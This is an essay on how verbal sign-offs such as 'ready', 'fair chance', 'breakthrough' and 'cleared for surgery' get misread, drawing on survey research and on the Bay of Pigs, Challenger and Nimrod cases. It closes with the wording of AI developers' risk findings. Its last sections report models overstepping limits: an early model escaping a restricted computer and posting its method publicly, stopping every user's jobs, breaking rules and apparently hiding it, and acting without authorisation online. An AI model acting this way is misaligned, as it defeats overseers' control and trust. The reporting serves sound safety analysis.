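*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews which suggest that each person uses likelihood words consistently, but that people differ from one another. One person may always use "likely" for a chance of at least 50%, and another for at least 75%. If people are this consistent, a releasing party who worked with one assessor for long enough could learn what she meant by such words.

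Other research is less encouraging because it shows that the same person can read a phrase differently depending on the context, such as how common the event is to begin with. Wintle and colleagues cite a study in which weather forecasters, though trained to associate particular phrases with particular numbers, varied as much as other people when the context changed. An executive who has learned what "unlikely" means in an assessor's reports about offensive jokes can't safely assume it means the same in the same assessor's reports about cyberattacks.

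Budescu and his co-authors cite a 2003 study by Patt and Schrag, who found that people who send a probability word understand it differently from people who receive it, and that both readings also vary with the severity of the event. This complicates release decisions because the severity of a failure depends on who gets the model, and the lead and the executive in the invented case had very different users in mind.

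Phrases with the same numerical meaning can also lead to different decisions. In an experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told it had "some possibility" of helping as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. Likewise, an assessor with inconclusive results could change a release decision by writing that a model "shows promise on safety" rather than that its safety "remains uncertain". Neither statement would be false, so an assessor who wants or fears the release could easily steer the decision.

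Readers' own views can also affect how they interpret these words. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's readings and their attitudes to climate change, but Wintle and colleagues report that later, larger surveys by Budescu's group found that readings varied with ideology and beliefs about the climate. Wintle and colleagues did not detect an effect of political orientation on people's best estimates for intelligence statements, but they asked about politics in general rather than support for a particular foreign policy. The closest equivalent to such support in an AI release would be already wanting to launch, and the climate results give some reason to expect that this would affect a person's reading.

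### Approval labels on drugs

"Ready" is in some ways more like "approved" than like "likely". Readers take it to mean that somebody qualified has looked at the evidence and reached a verdict, and they then guess what the evidence must have been. Experiments on drug labels show what people guess.

In 2011 Schwartz and Woloshin ran a randomised trial over the internet with about 3,000 people in the United States. Thirty-nine percent believed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approves only "extremely effective" drugs (Henry, 2011, *Even brief explanations help patients make better medication decisions*). Many also thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects. In fact, the FDA may approve a drug based on a surrogate outcome, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer.

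Schwartz and Woloshin then tested whether short explanations would help people choose between drugs. The explanations pointed out that a drug's benefit is uncertain when approval rests on a surrogate outcome, and that the safety of new drugs is uncertain. They improved people's choices, and those without advice worked as well as those with it, according to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*. For assessors who feel that recommending for or against a release is not their job, this suggests that stating what is unknown can be enough. Unlike most of the likelihood experiments, the trial measured choices, although Medical Xpress' *U.S. public may not be aware of important uncertainties about drug benefits* (2011) notes that they were hypothetical.

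The clearest test of a single approval word is a 2015 trial by Krishnamurti and colleagues. The FDA can designate a drug a "breakthrough" therapy when preliminary evidence suggests an advantage over existing treatments. According to AJMC's *Dissecting the Patient Perception of FDA's Breakthrough Designation* (2015), the researchers randomly assigned 597 American adults to read one of five descriptions of a lung cancer drug that had won conditional approval because it shrank tumours. One gave only the facts, including that the drug met the criteria for the designation, without using the word "breakthrough". The other four each added "promising", "breakthrough" or one of two explanations of the drug's status.

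When readers saw only the facts, 11% rated the drug "very" or "completely" effective. That share rose to 25% when the description included "breakthrough" and to 23% when it included "promising". Adding "breakthrough" also raised the share who thought the supporting evidence was strong or extremely strong from 43% to 63%, although the evidence was identical.

These readers' interpretation was reasonable, since Grice's maxims suggest that a regulator that chooses to call a drug a breakthrough has a reason to. But the FDA didn't choose the word, because Congress had fixed the name of the designation. Consultant360's *FDA's 'breakthrough drug' terminology confuses the public* describes "breakthrough" as an aspirational term meant to help speed up approvals. Something similar can happen when a sign-off form offers only "ready" and "not ready". The assessor ticks "ready" because nothing else on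 the form fits, and the executive assumes that the assessor chose the word carefully.

Explanations helped here too. Of the people who read the "breakthrough" version, 31% wrongly believed that the drug was proven to save lives, compared with 10% to 16% of those who read a version with an explanation. Adding about a sentence of explanation therefore reduced the error by about half to two-thirds.

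Not every disclaimer will work as well. Craven (2026), in *Study*, reports on a survey by Chen and colleagues of 1,597 people, mostly cancer survivors, who read a disclaimer from proposed US legislation. According to the disclaimer, a drug was conditionally approved for a limited population, had not received full approval and might lose its conditional approval at short notice. Still, 51.6% believed the drug had undergone extensive safety testing, and only 12.6% believed it hadn't. Since there seems to have been no comparison group, we can't tell whether the disclaimer changed these beliefs.

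One possible reason for the difference is that Schwartz and Woloshin's explanations described the uncertainty directly, while the disclaimer gave the drug's legal status and readers had to work out what that implied about the evidence. If this is right, an executive would learn less from "conditionally approved for release" than from "nobody has tested this model with email access". But the studies differ in too many other ways to show whether it is.

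### From survey volunteers to releasing parties

None of the experiments described here asked anyone to decide whether to release an AI model. Most participants were laypeople reading a few sentences about something they had no power over, whereas a releasing party knows the subject, has a lot at stake and can ask what a statement means.

Expertise reduces misreading somewhat. Wintle and colleagues found that people who were better with numbers followed the official ranges more closely, though the correlation was moderate, at 0.25. Technical executives would therefore probably make fewer errors than the Illinois volunteers did. But professional estimators disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant even though they had written the phrase themselves. Ho and colleagues also found that intelligence analysts' readings of probability words did not match their own organisations' definitions,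 although the groups studied were small and other research has found a closer match.

*Physicians Lack Understanding of What 'Breakthrough' Designation Means, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2016) describes a survey of nearly 700 American physicians by Kesselheim and colleagues. Seventy-three percent wrongly believed that FDA approval means a drug is about as effective as others already approved, and 52% wrongly believed that a "breakthrough" designation requires randomised trials. When the physicians had to choose between two identical hypothetical drugs that both met the breakthrough criteria, 94% picked the one that carried the label, as did 92% of participants in the trial with the public.

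The 94% shows which way the word pushes physicians but not how hard, because when two drugs are identical, even a very slight preference for the label decides the choice. The mistaken beliefs are more worrying, because they concern the evidence behind a verdict that physicians rely on in their daily work. Specialists did better than general internists, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Survey finds most physicians do not understand FDA approval process*. Herink, Johnston and colleagues (2022), in *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards and the Breakthrough Therapy*, found that 78% of 226 pharmacists in advanced clinical practice correctly answered at least two of three questions on the designation. So knowledge of the certification process seems to matter more than general expertise. An executive who has run evaluations will probably read "ready" more accurately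 than one who has spent a career in sales.

The biggest difference between these experiments and a real release is that people in a real release can ask questions. But people ask only when they notice that something is unclear, and Budescu and his co-authors describe an "illusion of communication", in which everyone assumes that others understand the words as they do. The members of Kent's board could have compared the odds they had in mind at any meeting, but Kent asked only after a chance remark from an outsider. A releasing party close to a launch may also prefer not to ask.

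The results that held among both laypeople and professionals should therefore carry over best: people differ widely on what the same word means, and an approval label makes a product more attractive than the same facts without it. The benefit of putting numbers next to words should carry over too, because it depends mostly on people not looking up definitions. The tendency to read probabilities as closer to 50% is less certain to carry over, since it changes with the task, and a releasing party who wants to launch has a motive to read them as further from 50%.

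Researchers could adapt Krishnamurti's design to test this directly. Executives would all read the same evaluation results, but one group would see only the results, a second would also see the word "ready", and a third would see "ready" and a line naming the untested tools. If "ready" has the same effect as "breakthrough" did, the second group would rate the evidence more highly than the first, and the added line would remove much of that increase in the third.

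## Four sign-offs outside AI: an invasion, a launch, an aircraft and surgery

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest evidence about real releasing parties comes from decisions outside AI. Investigators have reconstructed three disasters in enough detail to compare what an assessor wrote with what the people in charge believed. The fourth case, the medical opinion that "clears" a patient for surgery, is routine, and researchers have studied it through surveys and patients' charts.

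### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

In April 1961 a force of Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The CIA had trained them and President Kennedy had approved the landing. Castro's forces won within three days and killed or captured about 1,400 men, according to the Kennedy School of Government's *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*.

Ten weeks earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, had assessed the CIA's plan. In the *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, published by the Office of the Historian, they concluded that "timely execution of this plan has a fair chance of ultimate success", but they gave no odds for a "fair chance".

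The Chiefs said that success depended on "a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces", and that without either the Cuban army could eventually overrun the beachhead. They judged the supply arrangements "marginal at best" and said they would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance. They knew the exiles' fighting quality only from "second and third hand reports", so they asked for a team of officers to assess them in person.

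Even with these conditions attached, the phrase has at least two readings. It could mean the chance of success if an uprising happened, or the overall chance, including the possibility that nobody rose up. If an uprising had even odds, and the invasion would succeed 60% of the time with one and never without one, the first reading gives 60% and the second gives 30%. The Chiefs' sentence attaches no condition to the "fair chance", but the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume X* paraphrases it as a fair chance if significant local support developed within two days. The published memorandum sets no such deadline. If a historian working at leisure could add this condition, Kennedy's advisers could easily have overlooked one that the memorandum did contain.

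The Chiefs also used "fair chance" for different goals in different parts of the document. In an annex, they applied it to holding a beachhead long enough to set up a provisional government, rally volunteers and set off uprisings. In the conclusions, which a busy reader would see first, they applied it to "ultimate success", which seems to mean Castro's fall.

The Chiefs had assessed a landing near the town of Trinidad, but Kennedy thought it would make American involvement too obvious, and on March 11 he asked for a less conspicuous plan. Four days later the CIA proposed landing at the Bay of Pigs, in a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new plan "feasible", though they thought Trinidad had better prospects and warned that the swamp's inaccessibility might limit support from the population. Since they had said that ultimate success depended on that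 support or on reinforcements, nobody could safely apply their "fair chance" assessment to the new plan.

Kennedy seems to have relied more on other assurances. At Trinidad, defeated invaders could have joined guerrillas in the nearby mountains, which made the plan more acceptable to him. On March 29 he asked whether they could still do so. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, told him that a defeated force would have to withdraw from Cuba. A study group under General Maxwell Taylor nevertheless later found that Kennedy and his senior officials had been "greatly influenced" by the belief that the force could turn to guerrilla warfare. Kennedy's remaining doubts largely disappeared on April 13, when Colonel Jack Hawkins, a marine, cabled that his confidence in the exiles had increased. Hawkins had seen the exiles at first hand, but he was also judging his own work, since he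 was helping to prepare them.

The Chiefs' written conditions proved sound. They had warned that the air strikes could fail if the Cubans had jets, but their list of Castro's aircraft included none. Castro did have jet trainers, which were very effective after Kennedy postponed a second strike on the airfields. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told senators that the agency had not known how these planes were armed. According to a draft CIA history, available from the National Security Archive, the agency did know, as did the exiles' pilots and the air staff. So the CIA, which was planning the invasion, probably had the information to resolve one of the Chiefs' doubts.

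The uprising caused similar confusion. Dulles told the Taylor group that the invasion had not aimed to start one immediately. Someone, apparently Robert Kennedy, objected that the president had expected a call for an uprising to coincide with the landing, and that Bissell had said on the first day that it would happen that night. Dulles answered that Bissell had probably meant sabotage by the underground. If both men were telling the truth, the president was counting on an immediate uprising that the CIA had not planned.

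It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Chiefs' wording. The Taylor group criticised them for giving the impression that they approved the Bay of Pigs plan despite their reservations. This finding is fairly credible because one of the group's four members, Admiral Burke, was one of the Chiefs. But another member was the president's brother, and the draft CIA history suggests that the record may have been skewed in the president's favour.

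Kennedy had also heard plenty of doubts about the plan. In January the Chiefs had told his defence secretary that an earlier version did "not assure the accomplishment of the objective", and Senator Fulbright argued against the invasion directly to Kennedy. But Kennedy was eager to see Castro gone and didn't want the embarrassment of disbanding the exiles. He might have called off the invasion if he had read a figure such as 30% instead of "fair chance", but he might also have set the figure aside as he did the other doubts.

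Kennedy had doubts too, and Dulles may not have known how strong they were. According to the draft history, Dulles reportedly told Sherman Kent, whose colleagues had disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant ten years earlier, that he wished he had known.

### *Challenger*, 1986

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. In the cold, rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, and hot gas had escaped. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission to investigate. Its report, published that June, traced the launch recommendation from the engineers who first objected to the officials who gave the final approval.

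The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised NASA in a telephone conference not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. Hot gas had got past a seal on that flight, and the forecast for the morning was much colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the engineers' data. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the break lasted about thirty. During the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund withdrew his objection.

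Lund later testified that Thiokol's staff had found themselves trying to prove that the joint would fail, and could not. Normally they had to show that a booster was safe. Thiokol changed its recommendation from "don't launch" to "launch" with the same inconclusive data and no new test, because the burden of proof had moved.

Joseph Kilminster, another vice-president, then signed a one-page assessment and faxed it to NASA. It contained much more than a bare "ready", including that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on the earlier flight, that colder rings would be harder and slower to seal, and that more gas might get past the first ring. It also included the claim that the second ring would hold if the first did not, and a recommendation to go ahead. But it set no minimum temperature, and it omitted that earlier that evening Thiokol had recommended against launching and that its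 engineers still opposed it.

NASA's readiness reviews had four levels. Contractors were at the bottom, followed by Marshall's project managers, then Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and finally Jesse Moore, who made the final decision. The Marshall managers considered the dispute settled at their level and did not pass it on, so Aldrich and Moore approved the launch without knowing about it.

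A formal condition got lost in the same way. In 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a "launch constraint" on the joint, which meant that no shuttle could fly until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He then waived it himself for one flight after another, including *Challenger*'s. Aldrich and Moore knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, so they couldn't tell a flight with a waived constraint from one that had never had a constraint.

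Better wording of Thiokol's final recommendation would have helped little, because nobody misunderstood it. Thiokol recommended launching, and NASA did. But information about who disagreed and why got no higher than two levels below the person who needed it.

The same launch produced an ambiguous statement that is less famous because it had nothing to do with the accident. Ice had formed on the launch tower overnight, and Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that falling pieces would damage it. That morning a Rockwell manager told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Rockwell's witnesses later described this as opposition to the launch, but Aldrich had taken it as a concern rather than an objection. The Commission called Rockwell's position ambiguous and, like Aldrich, found it difficult to conclude that the company had recommended against launching.

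Rockwell's sentence didn't stop the launch because the process allowed a launch to go ahead unless somebody objected. It would have done so if every contractor had been required to declare the launch safe. An AI evaluator who writes "we cannot confirm that the model is safe" may likewise fail to stop a release if the releasing party will proceed unless the evaluator explicitly objects.

The Challenger launch is better documented than the Bay of Pigs invasion. The Commission interviewed more than 160 people, and the signed fax survives. The Commission's claim about what would have happened otherwise is less secure. It thought it "highly unlikely" that the officials in charge would have launched had they known all the facts, but it could only make that judgement after seven people had died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), found that the Marshall managers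 had broken no rules. She argued that over several years engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the O-rings as normal. If so, Aldrich and Moore might have heard about the dispute and still accepted Marshall's assurance that the risk was familiar.

### The Nimrod safety case, 2004

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the government's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

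The Nimrod already had a safety case, which was meant to find hazards like this one before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, drew up the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

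BAE had left many hazards "Open", meaning unresolved, or "Unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. Each label was a kind of condition, since somebody still had to do that work before the aircraft could count as safe. At handover meetings in 2004, however, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task and they could sign it off. The inquiry found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left this way, according to the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

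QinetiQ's agreement should have given the ministry a second opinion. But the summary describes both QinetiQ and the project team as "lulled into a false sense of security" by what BAE told them, so QinetiQ's opinion largely repeated BAE's. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the inquiry's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". One such question would have been how many hazards were still open. The sign-off looked like the agreement of three organisations, but two of them were relying on the third.

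The project team's leader, Air Commodore George Baber, told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have passed as safe to fly if his team had known then what it knew by the time of the inquest, according to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. This suggests he had taken the exercise as a judgment on whether the aircraft was safe. But a completed analysis can still leave a hazard unresolved. The word "complete" needs the same care in AI evaluations, because an evaluation can be complete and still have alarming findings.

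If the inquiry was right that BAE hid unfinished work from its customer, the case is only partly about ambiguity, because a more precise word than "complete" would not have made the company honest. What the project team and QinetiQ did is closer to the invented AI case, because they accepted a reassuring summary without finding out what it left out.

They may also have had reasons not to ask, since more work on the safety case would have taken money and time. The Nimrod Review's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* describes heavy financial pressure on the ministry, whose logistics organisation had a goal of cutting output costs by 20% between 2000 and 2006. In a 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave described the accident's deeper causes as organisational and managerial.

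People have disputed parts of this account. BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). A critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, accuses Haddon-Cave of ignoring evidence that the airworthiness system had begun to fail before 1998. The inquiry had no statutory powers and worked on the ministry's premises with some of its staff, though the London Review of Books considers its independence beyond doubt. These objections give little reason to doubt that BAE handed over a safety case with many hazards open. They are more about who deserves the blame.

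### "Cleared for surgery"

Surgeons and anaesthetists often ask a cardiologist for an opinion before a patient with heart disease has surgery. Katz, Barnhart and colleagues (1998), in *A survey on the intended purposes and perceived utility*, examined the charts of 55 consecutive patients over 50 who had had such a consultation. In 40% of cases, the cardiologist recommended nothing beyond "proceed with case", "cleared for surgery" or "continue current medications".

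The study also surveyed doctors in the New York area about whether they felt obliged to follow a cardiologist's advice. About 80% of surgeons did, compared with 17% of anaesthetists, so a surgeon could treat a note in a patient's chart almost as an instruction while the anaesthetist treated it as an opinion. Most surgeons and cardiologists thought clearing the patient was an important purpose of the consultation, but anaesthetists considered it unimportant. Only 28% of the surgeons and 48% of the anaesthetists returned the questionnaire, so the true percentages could be different, but non-response alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

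Surgeons also disagree about whether the purpose of a consultation is to "clear" a patient. PausJenssen, Ward and Card (2008), in *An internist's role in perioperative medicine*, asked surgeons in Saskatoon, Canada, why they consulted internists (specialists in general adult medicine). Of the 42 who replied, 19 agreed that the purpose was to "clear" a patient and 14 disagreed. The paper also reports that doctors in Katz's survey, even within one specialty, gave different answers when asked who has the primary authority to declare that a non-urgent operation may proceed. This is more worrying for anyone designing a sign-off, because a cardiologist can write "cleared" as advice, a surgeon can read it as the decision, and the operation can go ahead without anybody having weighed the risks as a whole.

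A similar gap can arise in what the patient is told. In Saskatoon, 33 surgeons wanted the internist to tell the patient about the risks and seven did not. If the internist and the surgeon each assume the other will do it, the patient is left uninformed.

Part of the trouble starts with the request. *Preoperative Cardiology Consultation* cites a review of 202 requests at a university hospital, of which 108 were for an "evaluation", 79 were for "clearance", nine were for nothing in particular and only six contained a specific question. Yet 34 of the 42 Saskatoon surgeons said that they consulted internists about specific problems. The two studies covered different hospitals and specialists, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But a surgeon could easily have a question in mind, write "please clear", and believe that he had asked it. A releasing party who asks an evaluation team whether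 a model is "ready" is making the same kind of request, and has little reason to complain if the answer is equally brief.

Doctors could often say more than "cleared". *Preoperative Cardiology Consultation* describes a study that counted six risk factors, such as a history of heart failure, in 4,315 patients having major surgery. Cardiac complications occurred in 0.4% of patients with no risk factors, 0.9% with one, 7% with two and 11% with the most. A cardiologist could write "cleared" for a patient in any of these groups. Whether "cleared" is sound advice can also depend on the hospital, because the risk varies between hospitals. Surgery on the carotid artery in the neck usually counts as intermediate-risk, but it should count as high-risk in a hospital that rarely performs it and has a cardiac complication rate above 5%.

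Grades such as "low risk" remove the difficulty only if everybody uses the same scale. *Perioperative Risk*, a recent review, found that European, American and Canadian guidelines still define low, moderate and high risk differently.

Some doctors would abandon clearance. *Giving anesthesiologists what they want* argues that the purpose of a consultation is to get the patient's existing illnesses under the best possible control before surgery. On this view, a useful note describes the patient's condition and what would improve it, and leaves the decision to the surgical team.

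None of these studies shows that a bare "cleared" harmed anyone. It may often be harmless, because an anaesthetist who doesn't feel bound by the note will usually also examine the patient. This is probably why many short verdicts survive in medicine, and it limits how far the surgical case applies to AI. In the invented case, no one examined the model again between the lead's message and the release.

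### Cases chosen because they failed

The first three cases are famous because they ended badly. Anyone who searches a disaster's records for an unheeded caveat will nearly always find one, since most large projects go ahead with problems outstanding. The National Audit Office (2000), which audits British government spending, examined how the Ministry of Defence accepted new equipment in general and found that only 40% of accepted equipment fully met operational requirements. The ministry often dealt with shortfalls through "provisos", which let equipment into service with some matters unresolved. The auditors found that using provisos flexibly could bring operational benefits.

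If 60% of acceptances involve a shortfall, then even if every disaster followed an acceptance with a shortfall, such an acceptance would be only about 1.7 times as likely as the average one to end in disaster (1 ÷ 0.6). A shortfall against requirements is not the same as an open safety hazard, and some shortfalls are far worse than others, but these figures still make the mere presence of open items at the Nimrod handover weaker evidence than it looks. The case stands out because of the number and seriousness of the open items and BAE's failure to disclose them.

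Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the right warning. The Chiefs' memorandum reached 17 conclusions about the invasion. Besides the uprising and the supplies, the Chiefs worried about how to load the ships and where the guerrillas should fight, and thought the exiles should be able to withstand the first counterattacks. An adviser reading the list in February 1961 could not have known which items would decide the outcome. Similarly, evaluators who attach 17 caveats to a "ready" for an AI model may later prove right about one of them without having helped the releasing party much.

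The people who acted on these verdicts often wanted a favourable answer, and so did some of those who gave them. Dulles told the Taylor group that the proponents of an operation "always try to sell it", and called this human nature. Bissell said years later that by March 1961 he and his colleagues were "psychologically and every other way committed". When a word permits a decision that both sides already want, the documents alone seldom show whether a misunderstanding was honest or convenient. Later testimony is of limited help, because the assessor then has a reason to stress the caveats and the releasing party has a reason to say that nobody explained them.

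A better sample would consist of sign-offs that researchers chose before they knew the outcomes. It would include launches that went ahead over an engineer's objection and landed safely, and invasions given a "fair chance" that succeeded. The surgical charts come closest to this, because Katz and his colleagues took consecutive patients regardless of how their operations went.

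## The wording of AI developers' risk findings

AI developers publish their risk findings, often with a hundred pages or more of test results, so outsiders can compare the wording with the release that followed. Developers commonly write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, that a result is "inconclusive", or that a risk is "low" or "very low".

### "Cannot rule out" and "inconclusive"

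In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI for the first time treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that brings extra safeguards under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this programming model reached the High threshold, but applied the label as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

OpenAI claimed only that it could not rule out the capability, and did not say how likely it was. A hurried reader would take "High" to mean that the model has the capability. The label supported a release with several layers of safeguards against attackers, though critics later disputed whether OpenAI had done everything its framework required.

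Seven months later, Anthropic faced similar uncertainty and chose the opposite label. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model with two levels of safeguards, called Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted users. In one test, a version without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the range for Tier 2, which Anthropic reserves for models that can run such campaigns from start to finish with very little human oversight. Anthropic called the result inconclusive and did not place the model in Tier 2, explaining that the test appeared saturated, or too easy to be informative, and that the targets were simulated.

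These are good reasons to doubt that the score proves the capability, but they don't suggest that the capability is absent. A higher score could not have proved the capability either, because success against simulated targets cannot prove that a model can manipulate real people. If Anthropic requires proof before it applies the label, it needs a test that could provide that proof.

Suppose a dangerous capability starts at 60 on some scale, and tests place a model between 50 and 75. A developer that applies the higher label unless it can rule out the danger will call this model "High", while one that waits for proof will put it in the lower tier. Someone who compares only the labels will think the first developer has the more dangerous model, although the evidence is identical.

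OpenAI's label activated cybersecurity safeguards, whereas Anthropic's executive summary describes safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but none that followed from the manipulation result.

A developer may keep its safeguards even when it judges that a model falls below a risk threshold. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Fable 5.1 fell short of CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It still released the model with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. In cybersecurity, it chose a wide safety margin that also blocks some harmless requests.

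Anthropic does not always require proof that a model has crossed a risk threshold before applying stronger protections. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes its decision on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 definitively crossed its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger protections that the threshold required. The burden of proof can therefore vary within a company, and readers have to check which one applies to each finding.

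Sometimes the threshold itself is ambiguous. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview defined CB-2 as the ability to "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams make novel weapons with catastrophic potential. It acknowledged that under a "very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already did this, because they make such teams more productive in general. Anthropic took the threshold to mean much greater help, like continuous access to a world-leading expert. It concluded that the model fell short of that and said it would probably revise the wording. By September, it was describing CB-2 as the ability to replace rare expert talent.

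The narrower reading is sensible, and Anthropic pointed out that it resembles wording from an earlier version of its policy. But an outsider with only the current policy could reasonably have expected the opposite verdict.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has also repeatedly rated the risk that a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, contributes to a catastrophe.

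| Published | Model | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models generally | "low" |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

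The 2025 rating comes from a pilot report (Anthropic, 2025), and no release depended on it. The finding covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It relied on limited model capabilities, a lack of consistent dangerous goals, similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening any one of these could greatly increase the risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announced the same finding as "very low, but not fully negligible". The difference in wording is trivial, but it suggests that the words did not come from a fixed scale.

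Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview replaced "not negligible" with a comparison to previous models. The comparison gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it would be true whether the model was twice or ten times as risky as its predecessor. Anthropic also did not consider risks from external use in its "very low" rating, because only a small set of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview. A releasing party could not simply apply that rating to a general public release.

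Anthropic also published another version of this update, apparently a revision. The rating is the same but the outlook is more modest, a change that anyone who follows only the rating would miss. In one version, Anthropic believed it had "an achievable path" to keeping risks low. In the more modest version, it claimed an achievable path only to "significant improvement", and only for the failures it had already identified.

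The rating changed on August 14. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed that summer's incidents to a failure of operational security and to problems with the models' alignment, including motivated reasoning.

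In September Anthropic explained that "low" reflected "increased uncertainty" after the incidents. More uncertainty can raise a risk even if the most likely estimate stays the same. Suppose a developer was sure that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1%. After an incident, it still thinks 0.1% is the most likely figure but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is 2%. The average is now 0.29%, nearly three times as high. A releasing party told only that the risk rose from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether the models behaved worse than expected or the developer became less sure. More testing could help if the developer is unsure, but a model known to be worse needs better safeguards or a smaller release.

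The ratings also don't correspond to how widely Anthropic released its models. It withheld Mythos Preview, which had a "very low" risk rating, from general release, but made Fable 5.1 generally available 18 days after changing the rating to "low". Other considerations decided both releases. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking abilities, and said that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require the restriction. The policy's ratings cover misalignment, automated research and chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic could state that "catastrophic risks remain low" and still judge that the public should not have the model.

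A rating can also depend on a safeguard that wasn't fully in place. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", relying partly on classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges). In August it disclosed that these filters had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A blogger's reading, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the rating was retroactively downgraded as a result. The gap may have added little danger, since contractors may be unlikely to want such weapons. But Anthropic, like the evaluation lead in the invented case, had assumed that a filter was on.

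### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but believed it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. It explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, tends to work in ways that are harder for users to follow, and is reliable enough that users are encouraged to supervise it less.

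Suppose an old model does something seriously wrong once in 100,000 tasks and a new one once in 500,000. If the old model performs a million tasks, there will be about ten incidents. If people trust the new model with four million, there will be about eight. If each of the new model's incidents does three times as much damage, the total harm will be 2.4 times as great, even though the new model is a fifth as likely to do something seriously wrong on any given task.

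Early versions of Mythos Preview caused rare but serious incidents. During a test, one followed instructions to break out of a restricted computer and email the researcher, but then also posted details of its method on public websites. Another, when asked to stop one evaluation job, stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions broke rules and then appeared to hide it. Anthropic did not see behaviour this severe in the final version.

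The two descriptions of Mythos Preview are therefore consistent, but they support different decisions. An executive who wants a wide release could accurately quote "best-aligned", and a colleague who opposes it could accurately quote "greatest alignment-related risk". "Best-aligned" compares the model's behaviour with that of Anthropic's other models, which doesn't establish whether any of them is safe enough for a given use.

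An earlier decision about the same model also went further than the evidence supported. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use Mythos Preview widely. It described the review as successful and made an early version available inside the company on February 24. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not at first known how much risk these early versions posed. A 24-hour review could not have revealed much about behaviour that appears once in 100,000 interactions.

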